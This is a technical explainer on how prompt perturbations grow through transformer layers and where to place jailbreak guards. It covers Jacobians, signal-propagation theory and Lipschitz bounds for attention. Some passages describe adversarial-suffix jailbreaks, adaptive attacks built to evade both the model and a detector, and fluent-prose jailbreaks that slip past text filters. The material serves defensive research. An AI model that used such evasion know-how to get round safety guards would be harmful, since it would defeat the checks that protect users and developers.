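# How input perturbations grow through the layers of a transformer, and where to place a guard

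## Perturbations, layers and guards

A transformer language model computes its answer to a prompt in a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and larger models have more. A slight change to the prompt changes the numbers inside the layers, and the difference between the new numbers and the old ones is called a *perturbation*. Each layer can enlarge the perturbation, shrink it or turn it in another direction.

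Perturbations matter for safety because some small changes to a prompt have large effects on the answer. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks are elaborate stories, while others add an *adversarial suffix* to the plain request. The suffix is a string, often gibberish, found by automated search. The best-known search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

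A *guard* is any mechanism that a developer adds to detect, block or correct harmful or manipulated input. It can act on the text, on the numbers in some layer, or on the finished answer. If layers amplify perturbations, an attack is small near the input and larger near the output. But a perturbation's size, how easy it is to detect and how much it affects the answer need not coincide, so growth alone does not determine where to place a guard.

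### One prompt, layer by layer

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, which write their answer one piece at a time, computing each piece from everything before it. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (updated April 2026) finds that recent models are still structurally similar to GPT-2, from 2019. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of this computation in detail.

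The model's tokenizer first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a row in a table called the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, or list of numbers, with 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. The model starts with this vector at each token position, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

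A layer has two parts. The *attention* block moves information between positions. At each position, each of its heads computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions (the weights add up to one), forms a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the current vector. The *feed-forward* block, or MLP, then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, with $h_l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$:

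$$\hat h_l = h_l + \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

*Norm* is a normalisation step that rescales each token's vector to a standard size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, the variant in the Llama models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In these "pre-norm" models, each block receives a normalised copy of the stream, but the stream itself is not rescaled.

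After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a change at one position cannot affect the positions before it. An adversarial suffix therefore leaves every vector of the request before it unchanged at every layer. The suffix can affect the answer only through its own tokens and the ones after them, including the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer.

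### The layer Jacobian and the chain rule

Let $h_l$ be the activations at layer $l$ for the original prompt and $h'_l$ those for the changed one. The perturbation at that layer is

$$\delta_l = h'_l - h_l.$$

A small perturbation $\delta_l$ to the input of layer $l$ becomes $\delta_{l+1} \approx J_l\,\delta_l$ at its output. Here $J_l = \partial h_{l+1}/\partial h_l$ is the layer's *Jacobian*, the matrix of first derivatives, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. Each layer adds a term $f_l(h_l)$ to its input $h_l$, so the Jacobian has the form $I + \partial f_l/\partial h_l$. The identity matrix $I$ carries the perturbation forward unchanged, and the second term adds the layer's response to it.

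The rest is repeated substitution. The first layer gives $\delta_1 \approx J_0\delta_0$. The next gives $\delta_2 \approx J_1\delta_1 \approx J_1J_0\delta_0$, and after $L$ layers

$$\delta_L \approx J_{L-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta_0.$$

The rightmost matrix in the product acts first. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed layer Jacobians for three trained models. They also start the product at an intermediate layer $l$ to follow a perturbation that enters there. A guard that edits activations at layer $l$ introduces such a perturbation, and the later layers apply the same matrices to this correction as to the attack.

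Because attention links all the positions, the full Jacobian for 100 tokens of 4,096 numbers each would have about 168 billion entries. Researchers therefore tend to study one position at a time or estimate only the strongest effect. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) estimate the strongest effect for attention by starting from a random direction and repeatedly applying the Jacobian and its transpose, which converges on the direction that the layer stretches most.

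The *gain* of a layer is a perturbation's length after the layer divided by its length before, and it depends on the perturbation's direction. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, and it scales each one by a factor called a *singular value*. The largest possible gain is the largest singular value.

### Why the largest gains do not multiply

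Take a model with two numbers in its stream and two layers, whose Jacobians are

$$J_0 = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two layers together can at most double a perturbation, because the product of their matrices is diagonal with entries $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ and $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. Multiplying the layers' separate largest gains, 3 and 4, gives a looser bound of 12. The actual gain is smaller because the first layer triples the first coordinate and halves the second, while the second layer shrinks the first coordinate to a fifth and quadruples the second. If the second layer's entries were swapped, both layers would stretch the first coordinate and the largest gain would be 12.

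*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) gives this as the general reason why such products overestimate. 

*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* explains that a layer's largest gain applies to a single direction, and the next layer may stretch a different one. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Virmaux and Scaman (2018) estimate that for a simple network of five layers, multiplying the layers' largest gains can overstate the network's gain by a factor of about 100 if the directions they stretch most are unrelated. Fernando and Guitchounts found that in trained language models, the directions one layer stretches most match those of the next hardly better than chance, so these models are closer to the unrelated case than to the aligned one. Formal worst-case bounds can be far looser. The bound in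 *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reached $10^{264}$ for a transformer that matched an ordinary model's accuracy.

The toy model also shows that a guard can erase the largest component of a perturbation and barely reduce its final length. The perturbation (1, 1), which has length 1.41, becomes (3, 0.5) after the first layer, with length 3.04, and (0.6, 2) after the second, with length 2.09. A guard between the layers that erases the larger component, the 3, removes 84% of the perturbation's length at that point but shortens the final perturbation by only 4%. Erasing the 0.5 instead would shorten the final perturbation by 71%.

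### Absolute and relative size

A perturbation can double in length on its way through a model and still shrink relative to the activation it is added to, because the activation gets longer too. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured the length, or norm, of the residual stream across a range of layers and found that it grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. In Qwen3-8B-Base, a perturbation that doubled in length would end up at less than half its original relative size (its length divided by the activation's).

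The stream grows because every block adds to it. Csordás and colleagues point out that at the start of training, all blocks add vectors of about the same expected length, because normalisation fixes the size of their inputs. Each new contribution is therefore a smaller part of the sum. Training could offset this by giving later layers larger weights, but most developers use weight decay, which penalises large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school-level maths problems, each layer's contribution relative to the stream held steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

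Relative size is what the next block receives. Jaca and colleagues write out the Jacobian of RMSNorm for a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, leaving aside the learned scaling weights:

$$J_{\text{RMS}} = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(I - \frac{hh^\top}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)$$

The bracket removes the component of the perturbation along $h$, because lengthening a vector does not change its normalised copy. The factor in front divides the rest by the length of $h$. So attention and the feed-forward block receive the relative perturbation without its component along $h$, multiplied by a constant. The same holds for the output scores, because the model normalises the stream again before computing them. The stream itself carries the full absolute perturbation forward. On the same data, a study that reports only absolute size can show amplification while one that reports only relative size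 shows damping.

Averaging norms across a prompt can also distort relative perturbations. Llama 3.1 8B's tokenizer puts a marker at the start of every text, and *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports a 310-fold spike in the norm at that position in layer 2. In a 100-token prompt, one vector with 310 times the norm of the others quadruples the average, so any relative perturbation computed from that average is four times too small.

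Growth in one model also does not carry over to the next. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls the increase well known in pre-norm transformers and lists designs that restrain it. Some scale down what enters or leaves each block, and others replace the single stream with several parallel ones. A design in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds each update at right angles to the stream, which cut the norm about 120-fold in one model.

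### Text moves in jumps

Nobody can change a prompt by a thousandth of a token. Swapping one word for another replaces a whole embedding vector, and the product of Jacobians, which describes infinitely small changes around the original prompt, may then be a poor guide. An exact version does exist for jumps of any size:

$$\delta_{l+1} = \left[\int_0^1 J_l(h_l + t\,\delta_l)\,dt\right]\delta_l$$

The single Jacobian is replaced by its average along the straight line between the two sets of activations. Most points on that line don't correspond to any text, and the average need not resemble the Jacobian at either end.

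This is why many experiments avoid text. Jaca and colleagues add random vectors of a fixed, tiny length to the embeddings to control the size of the change. Such experiments measure how sensitive a model is near a given prompt. An attacker, by contrast, has to move between separate points, but has an advantage over random noise because GCG keeps the moves that work.

A suffix creates positions that the original prompt did not have, so the original has nothing to subtract there. Comparing a request with and without a suffix therefore requires a position that both versions share, typically the last token before the answer.

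### Growth, detection and control

Three questions about a perturbation need separate answers: how much it grows, at which layers a classifier can detect it, and at which layers changing the activations changes the model's behavior.

A perturbation's size is a poor guide to how easily a classifier can detect it, because the classifier has to distinguish it from the ordinary variation between prompts. A large shift doesn't help if harmless rewording also produces it, while a small shift can be easy to detect in a direction where prompts otherwise barely differ. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* when they tried to read five emotions from the activations of models that handle text, sound and images. Assigning each example to the nearest class average was right 24 to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. After they rescaled the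 activations so that a few directions no longer dominated the rest, the same method was right more than 90% of the time.

How easily a layer can be read is also a poor guide to how well the model can be controlled there. Researchers usually read a model's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on them, and control the model by *steering*, which adds a chosen vector to the stream while the model runs. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers, Wang and colleagues found that their emotion probe worked best at the last layer. Adding a "joy" vector there, scaled to 12% of the stream's length, raised the output's joy score from a separate classifier by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than a random vector did. Adding the joy vector at four layers between the 10th and the 22nd raised the score by 0.55.

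The paper describes this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares four injections with one. At layer 18 alone, the effect was 0.15 on 30 prompts, with an error range that just reached zero. A fair comparison gives a gap closer to sevenfold, and even that is uncertain. The results across three models are more persuasive. The best layer for steering was always between 48 and 74% of the way through the network, while the best layer for reading ranged from 29 to 100%. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, the order was reversed, and reading peaked at an earlier layer than steering.

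In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for behaviours more relevant to a guard: deception, sycophancy and the recognition of high-stakes situations. The best layer for steering could be well before the best layer for detection. The best method for finding a direction also differed between the two tasks. For deception and high stakes, a logistic regression classifier gave the better detector, while the difference between the two classes' average activations gave the better steering vector. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. A designer therefore has to use separate evidence to choose a guard's *detection layer*, where it reads activations, and its *intervention layer*, where it changes them.

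A guard's control also depends on which tokens it edits. Csordás and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B an arithmetic question and a question that needed two facts, and replaced one token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average. This disturbed the answer up to about the middle of the network but did very little in the second half, seemingly because attention had already carried the useful information to later positions. Two questions are weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, a guard that edits only the user's tokens in the late layers acts after later positions have received the information.

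### What guards do and where they sit

A guard can *clean* the input, altering it so that a manipulation no longer works, whether or not the input was manipulated. It can *detect*, using what it reads to decide whether to let the exchange continue. Or it can *correct* the activations so that the model behaves as it should. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, sorts guardrails by whether they act before, during or after the model's computation, and by whether they only analyse the input or also modify it. A finer division is useful for questions about layer depth.

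| Position | What the guard works on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The prompt as the user wrote it | A filter for improbable strings; a program that rewords the prompt |
| Embeddings | Token vectors before the first layer | Random noise on the vectors |
| Middle layers | Activations that already combine context | A probe; a steering vector |
| Late layers | Activations close to the choice of a token | A probe; a correction just before the output |
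| Output | The answer, whole or in part | A second model that checks the answer and substitutes a refusal |

Guards on the text need no access to the model's internals, and a filter there can reject an input before the model runs. They are also the easiest guards to evade by changing the style of attack. According to the survey, a filter that blocks improbable text works only against attacks with unreadable suffixes, and a jailbreak in fluent prose passes through it.

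Layer 27 runs after layer 20, so a guard that detects at layer 27 and corrects at layer 20 cannot do both in one forward pass. It has to either run the prompt again or let the first pass finish and start correcting with the next token.

### How to measure an attack and a guard

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that get the outcome the attacker wants. It measures the whole system, because an attack has to get past both the guard and the model's own training. If a guard lets through 30% of jailbreak attempts and the model refuses two thirds of those, the attack success rate is 10%. To measure the guard separately, Wang, Ji and colleagues also report the share of attempts that pass it, which would be 30% in this example.

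A guard that blocks every request has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate needs to be read alongside the *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a guard that wrongly blocks even 1% of harmless requests blocks about 100 of them for every attack it receives.

Detectors usually produce a score, and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the standard measure of how well the scores work. Bajwa and Poesio define it as the probability that a random example of the behaviour gets a higher score than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

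AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks prompts, but a working guard also needs a threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector in the example catches two of the three harmful prompts and blocks neither of the two harmless prompts. At 0.3, it catches all three harmful prompts but also blocks one harmless prompt. Two guards with the same AUROC can therefore have quite different attack success and over-refusal rates.

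All these figures depend on which attacks were tested. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows about the guard and designs around it, for instance by searching for a suffix that defeats both the model and the detector. A low success rate for suffixes found before the guard existed is weak evidence that the guard will stop suffixes designed to evade it.

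## What an untrained transformer does to a perturbation

A network's weights are random before training. In a wide layer this randomness averages out, so a few formulas can predict whether two similar inputs drift together or apart with depth. Researchers developed this theory, called signal propagation, to work out which networks could be trained. It also gives a baseline for how much a perturbation grows in an untrained network.

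### Order and chaos

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) studies a plain deep network with no attention, residual stream or normalisation. Each layer multiplies its input by a random matrix, adds random biases and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$. The main example is tanh, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Two settings describe the network: $\sigma_w^2$, the layer's width times the variance of its weights, and $\sigma_b^2$, the variance of the biases.

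The mean squared entry of a layer's vector depends only on its value one layer earlier, and it settles at a fixed value $q^*$, often within four layers. From then on, every input's vector has the same length, so the vectors for two inputs can differ only in direction. If their correlation is $c$, their squared distance per entry is $2q^*(1-c)$.

Identical inputs stay identical, so a correlation of 1 remains 1. For nearly identical inputs, each layer multiplies the gap $1-c$ by

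$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)^2\right],$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$ and $z$ is a standard normal random number. Larger weights raise $\chi_1$, while the flat ends of tanh, where the slope is near zero, lower it. Since the squared distance is proportional to the gap, a small random perturbation has a typical gain of $\sqrt{\chi_1}$ per layer.

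If $\chi_1$ is below 1, the network is in the *ordered* phase, and any two inputs converge as they pass through the layers. If $\chi_1$ is above 1, it is in the *chaotic* phase, and nearby inputs separate until their correlation settles at some value below 1. The boundary, $\chi_1 = 1$, is the *edge of chaos*. At $\chi_1 = 0.9$, a perturbation shrinks to 19% of its length after 32 layers and to 0.5% after 100. At $\chi_1 = 1.1$, it grows 4.6-fold and 117-fold over the same depths, if it starts small enough that the separation doesn't level off first. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) expresses the same growth over $L$ layers as $e^{\lambda L}$, where $\lambda = \tfrac12\log\chi_1$ is the Lyapunov exponent, which physicists use to measure chaos.

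Networks that train well start near the edge. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed that in the ordered phase the gap between two inputs shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $\xi = -1/\log\chi_1$ layers, which is about 9.5 layers at $\chi_1 = 0.9$. At the edge, $\xi$ is infinite. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on images and found that training worked up to a depth of roughly $6\xi$, or 57 layers at $\chi_1 = 0.9$. Training needs gradients, and these travel backwards through the same Jacobians that carry perturbations forwards, so they vanish before reaching the early layers in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase.

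*Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) concludes that starting at the edge of chaos is necessary but not sufficient for the best training results. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) finds that the edge's position depends on the network's width, although correcting for this did not change the accuracy of one group of test networks by more than the error.

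### Attention averages tokens together

With attention, we can also compare tokens within the same prompt. Attention outputs are weighted averages over the same tokens, so they tend to resemble one another. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that in a network made only of attention layers, all tokens converge to the same vector. This is called *rank collapse* because a matrix whose rows are all identical has rank one.

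The tokens converge very quickly. If they differ from a common vector by $r$, one layer reduces the difference to at most a constant times $r^3$. With a constant of 1 and a starting difference of 0.5, the difference is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and $10^{-8}$ after three. Attention weights depend on the differences between tokens, so as the tokens become more alike, the weights become more even and the next layer averages the tokens more thoroughly.

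Attention that weights all tokens equally dilutes a perturbation to a single token. In a 100-token prompt, each position receives 1% of the change. Measured across all positions together, the perturbation leaving the attention head has a tenth of its original length, if the head's other matrices neither stretch nor shrink it. But a change that moves all 100 tokens in the same direction passes through the average at full size. Twenty suffix tokens that all push the same way would deliver 20% of their common shift to every position that attends equally to the whole prompt.

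The residual stream counteracts collapse because each token keeps its own vector and attention only adds to it. Dong and colleagues found that these skip connections are the main protection. Feed-forward blocks also slow collapse, and the more a block can stretch differences, the more it helps. However, they note that the same stretching makes the model less robust to input perturbations.

Skip connections alone don't stop tokens from becoming more similar with depth. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis et al., 2022) derives how token similarity changes from layer to layer, assuming even attention weights, linear feed-forward blocks and no normalisation. For a long prompt whose tokens start with a cosine similarity of 0.1, its formulas give 0.78 after 5 layers and 0.998 after 12. Scaling each block's output by $1/\sqrt L$ in a network of $L$ layers holds the similarity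 to about 0.23, however deep the network is. When all tokens are the same, the gradients for the matrices that compute the attention weights vanish, which stalls training. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) offers dropout as another remedy, because setting random entries to zero during training keeps the tokens from becoming identical.

The effect of normalisation depends on where it sits. Dong and colleagues argue that it cannot prevent collapse in a pure attention network, since rescaling cannot make identical tokens different. In a pre-norm transformer, it slows collapse considerably, because each successive block adds a smaller share of the stream. Alekseev (2026) derived the rate in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*. With the default starting weights of a common vision transformer, the gap between the similarity and 1 is inversely proportional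 to the cube root of depth, so it only halves between layers 12 and 100. In the network without normalisation, it halves about every layer.

Feed-forward blocks can also contribute to collapse. The widely used ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so its outputs have a positive average, which builds up in the stream. *Transforming Rank* (2026) found that LayerNorm slows the resulting loss of rank more than RMSNorm does, because it subtracts the mean before each block. Neither stops the loss in the pre-norm position, and only normalising a block's output, with the mean subtracted, did.

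### Attention that is too sharp

Attention can also fail by concentrating on too few tokens. A standard measure of this concentration is the entropy of a token's attention weights, $-\sum_j A_j\log A_j$, which is 4.6 for even weights over 100 tokens and 0 when one token gets all the weight. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) reports that very low entropy and unstable training occur together.

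Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, brought the two failures into one theory. In an untrained model, the scores that attention feeds into the softmax are random, which makes the problem equivalent to the random energy model from statistical physics. For normalised tokens, the scores have a standard deviation of $\beta\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\beta$ depends on the starting weights. In the limit of very long prompts, attention switches abruptly from spread out to concentrated at

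$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ is the average cosine similarity between tokens. Let $Y$ be the sum of a token's squared attention weights, which is near 0 when attention is spread over many tokens and 1 when it rests on a single token. Below $\beta_c$, $Y$ is 0, and above it $Y = 1-\beta_c/\beta$. One attention layer without a skip connection then changes the similarity to

$$\rho' = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)\,Y}.$$

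For a similarity of 0.5, the threshold $\beta_c$ is 2. At $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a similarity of 1, meaning complete collapse in a single layer. At $\beta = 4$, $Y$ is 0.5 and the similarity rises only to 0.67. But the starting weights determine by chance which few tokens receive most of the attention, and this is hard to undo in training.

A skip connection repairs only the collapse of the tokens. With a skip connection of strength $\alpha$ and attention outputs of standard scale, the map becomes

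$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\,(1+\alpha^2)}{\rho + (1-\rho)Y + \alpha^2}.$$

At $\beta = 1$, the similarity now rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when $\alpha = 1$ and to only 0.53 when $\alpha = 3$, instead of reaching 1. The skip connection does not spread out concentrated attention, so the theory recommends small query and key weights together with strong skip connections. Giorlandino and Goldt tested this on a 60-layer BERT-style encoder, in which every token attends to all the others, trained on simple stories. As predicted, models initialized in either collapse region failed to train. In prompts of realistic length, the transition is gradual and begins at about half of $\beta_c$.

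Longer prompts make collapse more likely, as *Mind the Gap* (2024) also found for random attention. To compensate, the scores should grow as $\log T$ according to *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), but as $\sqrt{\log T}$ according to Giorlandino and Goldt. The results differ because they use different models of attention. Chen and colleagues replace the random matrices with the identity, so each token matches itself best and overly sharp attention returns every token unchanged. With random scores, it picks arbitrary tokens instead. Trained attention is neither random nor the identity, so neither threshold applies directly to a finished chat model.

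The sharpness of attention matters for an attack in any model. A token that receives 60% of the attention at some position passes on 60% of its perturbation there, compared with 1% when attention is spread evenly over 100 tokens.

### The average gain of a whole transformer

Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, introduced a measure of average gain for networks with normalisation and residual connections but no attention, and Alekseev extended it to transformers. A partial Jacobian describes the part of a network between two chosen layers. For $n$ tokens with $d$ entries each, the *averaged partial Jacobian norm* (APJN) from layer $l$ to layer $l'$ is

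$$\mathcal J^{\,l',l} = \frac{1}{nd}\;\mathbb E\,\big\lVert J^{\,l',l}\big\rVert_F^2 .$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over random weights. The APJN is therefore the average squared gain for a perturbation in a random direction, and its square root is the typical gain.

In an untrained pre-norm transformer, the stream's mean squared entry grows in proportion to the layer number $b$. Each block receives only the relative perturbation, so later blocks respond less and less. Layer $b$ multiplies the APJN by about $1+\zeta/b$, and the product over all layers grows as a power of depth:

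$$\mathcal J^{\,b,0} \sim b^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{\tfrac12\sigma_{21}^2}{\tfrac12\sigma_{21}^2+\sigma_{OV}^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{21}$ and $\sigma_{OV}$ are the weight scales of the feed-forward and attention blocks, and $\zeta$ is the share of the residual stream's growth that comes from the feed-forward blocks. In a long prompt, attention dilutes the perturbation, so it adds almost nothing to the gain directly. But it also increases the norm of the residual stream, which reduces the gain from later blocks.

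Some recent designs replace LayerNorm with a function shaped like tanh, applied to each entry separately. As the stream grows, more entries land on the flat ends of the curve, where perturbations don't get through. This damping is weaker than LayerNorm's because the average squared slope falls as $1/\sqrt b$ rather than $1/b$. The APJN then grows as a stretched exponential, $e^{\sqrt{b/\lambda}}$, where $\lambda$ is now a constant set by the weights and the steepness of the curve. This is faster than any power of depth but slower than the exponential growth of a chaotic plain network.

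The table illustrates these laws with the vision transformer's default weights, which give $\zeta = 2/3$ and, for a tanh-like function of standard steepness, $1/\lambda \approx 0.25$. The entries are typical gains, which are square roots of the APJN. The tanh-like column includes a small correction that Alekseev derived. The last column shows the plain network at $\chi_1 = 1.1$.

| Layers | Pre-norm transformer | Tanh-like function instead of LayerNorm | Chaotic plain network |
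|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 11 | 117 |

The transformer laws leave out a constant factor, which the table sets to 1, so only the growth down each column is meaningful. As depth increases from 12 to 100 layers, the typical gain doubles in the pre-norm transformer, rises about fivefold with the tanh-like function, and rises 66-fold in the plain network.

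Between layers 12 and 100, the pre-norm perturbation doubles while the stream's length, which grows as $\sqrt b$, increases 2.9-fold, so the perturbation shrinks by about 30% relative to the stream. In Alekseev's pre-norm theory, the relative size falls for any starting weights, since $\zeta$ is below 1 whenever attention contributes to the stream. With the tanh-like function and the same weights, the relative size rises by about 70%.

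Alekseev compared the theory with an untrained 128-layer vision transformer on small photographs. For middle and deep layers, the theory usually predicted the gain from a given layer to the output to within a factor of 1.25 of the measured APJN. It was less accurate near the input, where it missed the overall scale of the pre-norm model's gain from the input, which the first few layers largely determine. In training, models with steep tanh-like functions failed beyond a certain depth, while the pre-norm model learned at about the same rate at every depth tested.

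### From average gain to attacks

According to signal-propagation theory, random perturbations grow slowly in pre-norm transformers and shrink relative to the residual stream. This weakens a simple argument for an early guard, which is that amplification compounds. If every layer enlarged an attack by 10%, it would be 21 times as large after 32 layers, so a guard near the input would face a much smaller perturbation. But the theory does not show that attacks also grow slowly, because an attacker does not choose a random direction.

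The worst-case gain can be much larger than the average. Suppose a Jacobian has 100 input directions, stretches one of them tenfold and erases the other 99. The average squared gain is 1, which would place the network at the edge of chaos, but an attacker who finds the stretched direction gets a gain of 10. By the same arithmetic, for 100 tokens of 4,096 entries each, the largest gain can be up to 640 times the typical one. A typical gain of 3.2 after 32 layers could therefore come with a worst-case gain of about 2,000. How close a real model comes to this limit depends on its weights and on the Lipschitz constant of its attention, which is the largest gain attention can have on any input.

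Researchers met the same problem when they tried to train very deep networks. *ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) explains that an average gain of 1 does not ensure efficient training, since the data may vary mostly in directions that the network stretches or erases. A stricter condition, *dynamical isometry*, requires all singular values of the Jacobian from input to output to be close to 1. The paper reports that in deep untrained transformers of the original design, many singular values were too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Its method, ReZero, multiplies each block's output by a learned number that starts at 0. Each layer therefore starts by passing on an exact copy of its input, with all singular values equal to 1, and the researchers trained 120-layer transformers this way. Training moves the learned numbers away from 0, so the singular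 values are guaranteed to equal 1 only at the start.

The theory also describes very small changes, but text can only change by whole tokens. *Randomly initialized autoencoders* (Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues, 2026) defines separate edges of chaos for small and for arbitrary perturbations in autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. Stability against tiny noise would not by itself protect a model from a 20-token suffix.

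Chat models also differ from the networks in these calculations in that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt note that their formulas fail for early tokens, which attend to little of the prompt, but hold approximately for tokens late in a long prompt. The formulas are therefore of some help in studying a suffix, which acts at the end of the prompt.

Training is the largest difference between these random networks and a useful model. A useful model has to react strongly to some small changes, such as the insertion of "not", and nothing in a random network singles those out. Training also makes attention select particular tokens, which removes the even averaging that dilutes a perturbation in Alekseev's calculation. He also ignores the effect of a perturbation on the attention weights, which is negligible in a wide random network but could be central to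 a suffix that draws attention away from the request. Fernando and Guitchounts included an untrained checkpoint of OLMo, an open language model, in their Jacobian measurements, so the effect of training can be checked directly.

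## Worst-case bounds for self-attention

An attacker can search for the prompt and the direction that a layer amplifies most, and the Lipschitz constant describes this worst case. A function is *$L$-Lipschitz* if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than $L$ times that distance, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest such $L$. The definition covers input changes of any size, including swapping one word for another. For a smooth function, the constant is the largest singular value of its Jacobian over all allowed inputs. The largest singular value at a single input is the *local* Lipschitz constant at that input.

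Most parts of a transformer are easy to bound. The Lipschitz constant of a matrix $W$ is its largest singular value, written $\lVert W\rVert$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists constants for the common nonlinear functions, such as 1 for ReLU and about 1.13 for GELU. Attention is harder to bound because the weights that multiply its input also depend on that input.

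### Moved values and moved weights

Let $x_j$ be the normalised vector that an attention head reads at position $j$. The head's output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = V\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix and $P_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The softmax function computes these weights from scores $s_{ij} = x_i^\top A^\top x_j$, where $A$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A small perturbation $\delta x$ then changes the output by

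$$\delta y_i \approx V\sum_j P_{ij}\,\delta x_j \;+\; V\sum_j P_{ij}\,(x_j-\bar x_i)\,\delta s_{ij},$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the weighted average of the vectors that position $i$ attends to and $\delta s_{ij}$ is the change in the score.

In the first sum, the attention weights stay fixed and the values change. Before $V$ is applied, the result at each position is a weighted average of the perturbations, so it cannot be longer than the longest of them. But attention can copy a perturbation to many positions. If all 100 positions of a prompt attend only to one token, a change to that token reaches every position at full size, and the perturbation's total length grows by a factor of $\sqrt{100} = 10$.

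In a chat model, a change affects only its own position and later ones, which limits this copying. If five more tokens follow a 20-token suffix before the answer begins, the suffix can affect 25 positions. Copying in one head can then enlarge the perturbation at most fivefold, regardless of the length of the request before the suffix.

In the second sum, the values stay fixed and the weights change. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this part has no upper limit if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. They use the case of a token whose vector is zero, so its scores are all zero and it attends to every token equally. A slight change to this token shifts its attention, which changes the output at a rate that depends on the variance of the other tokens.

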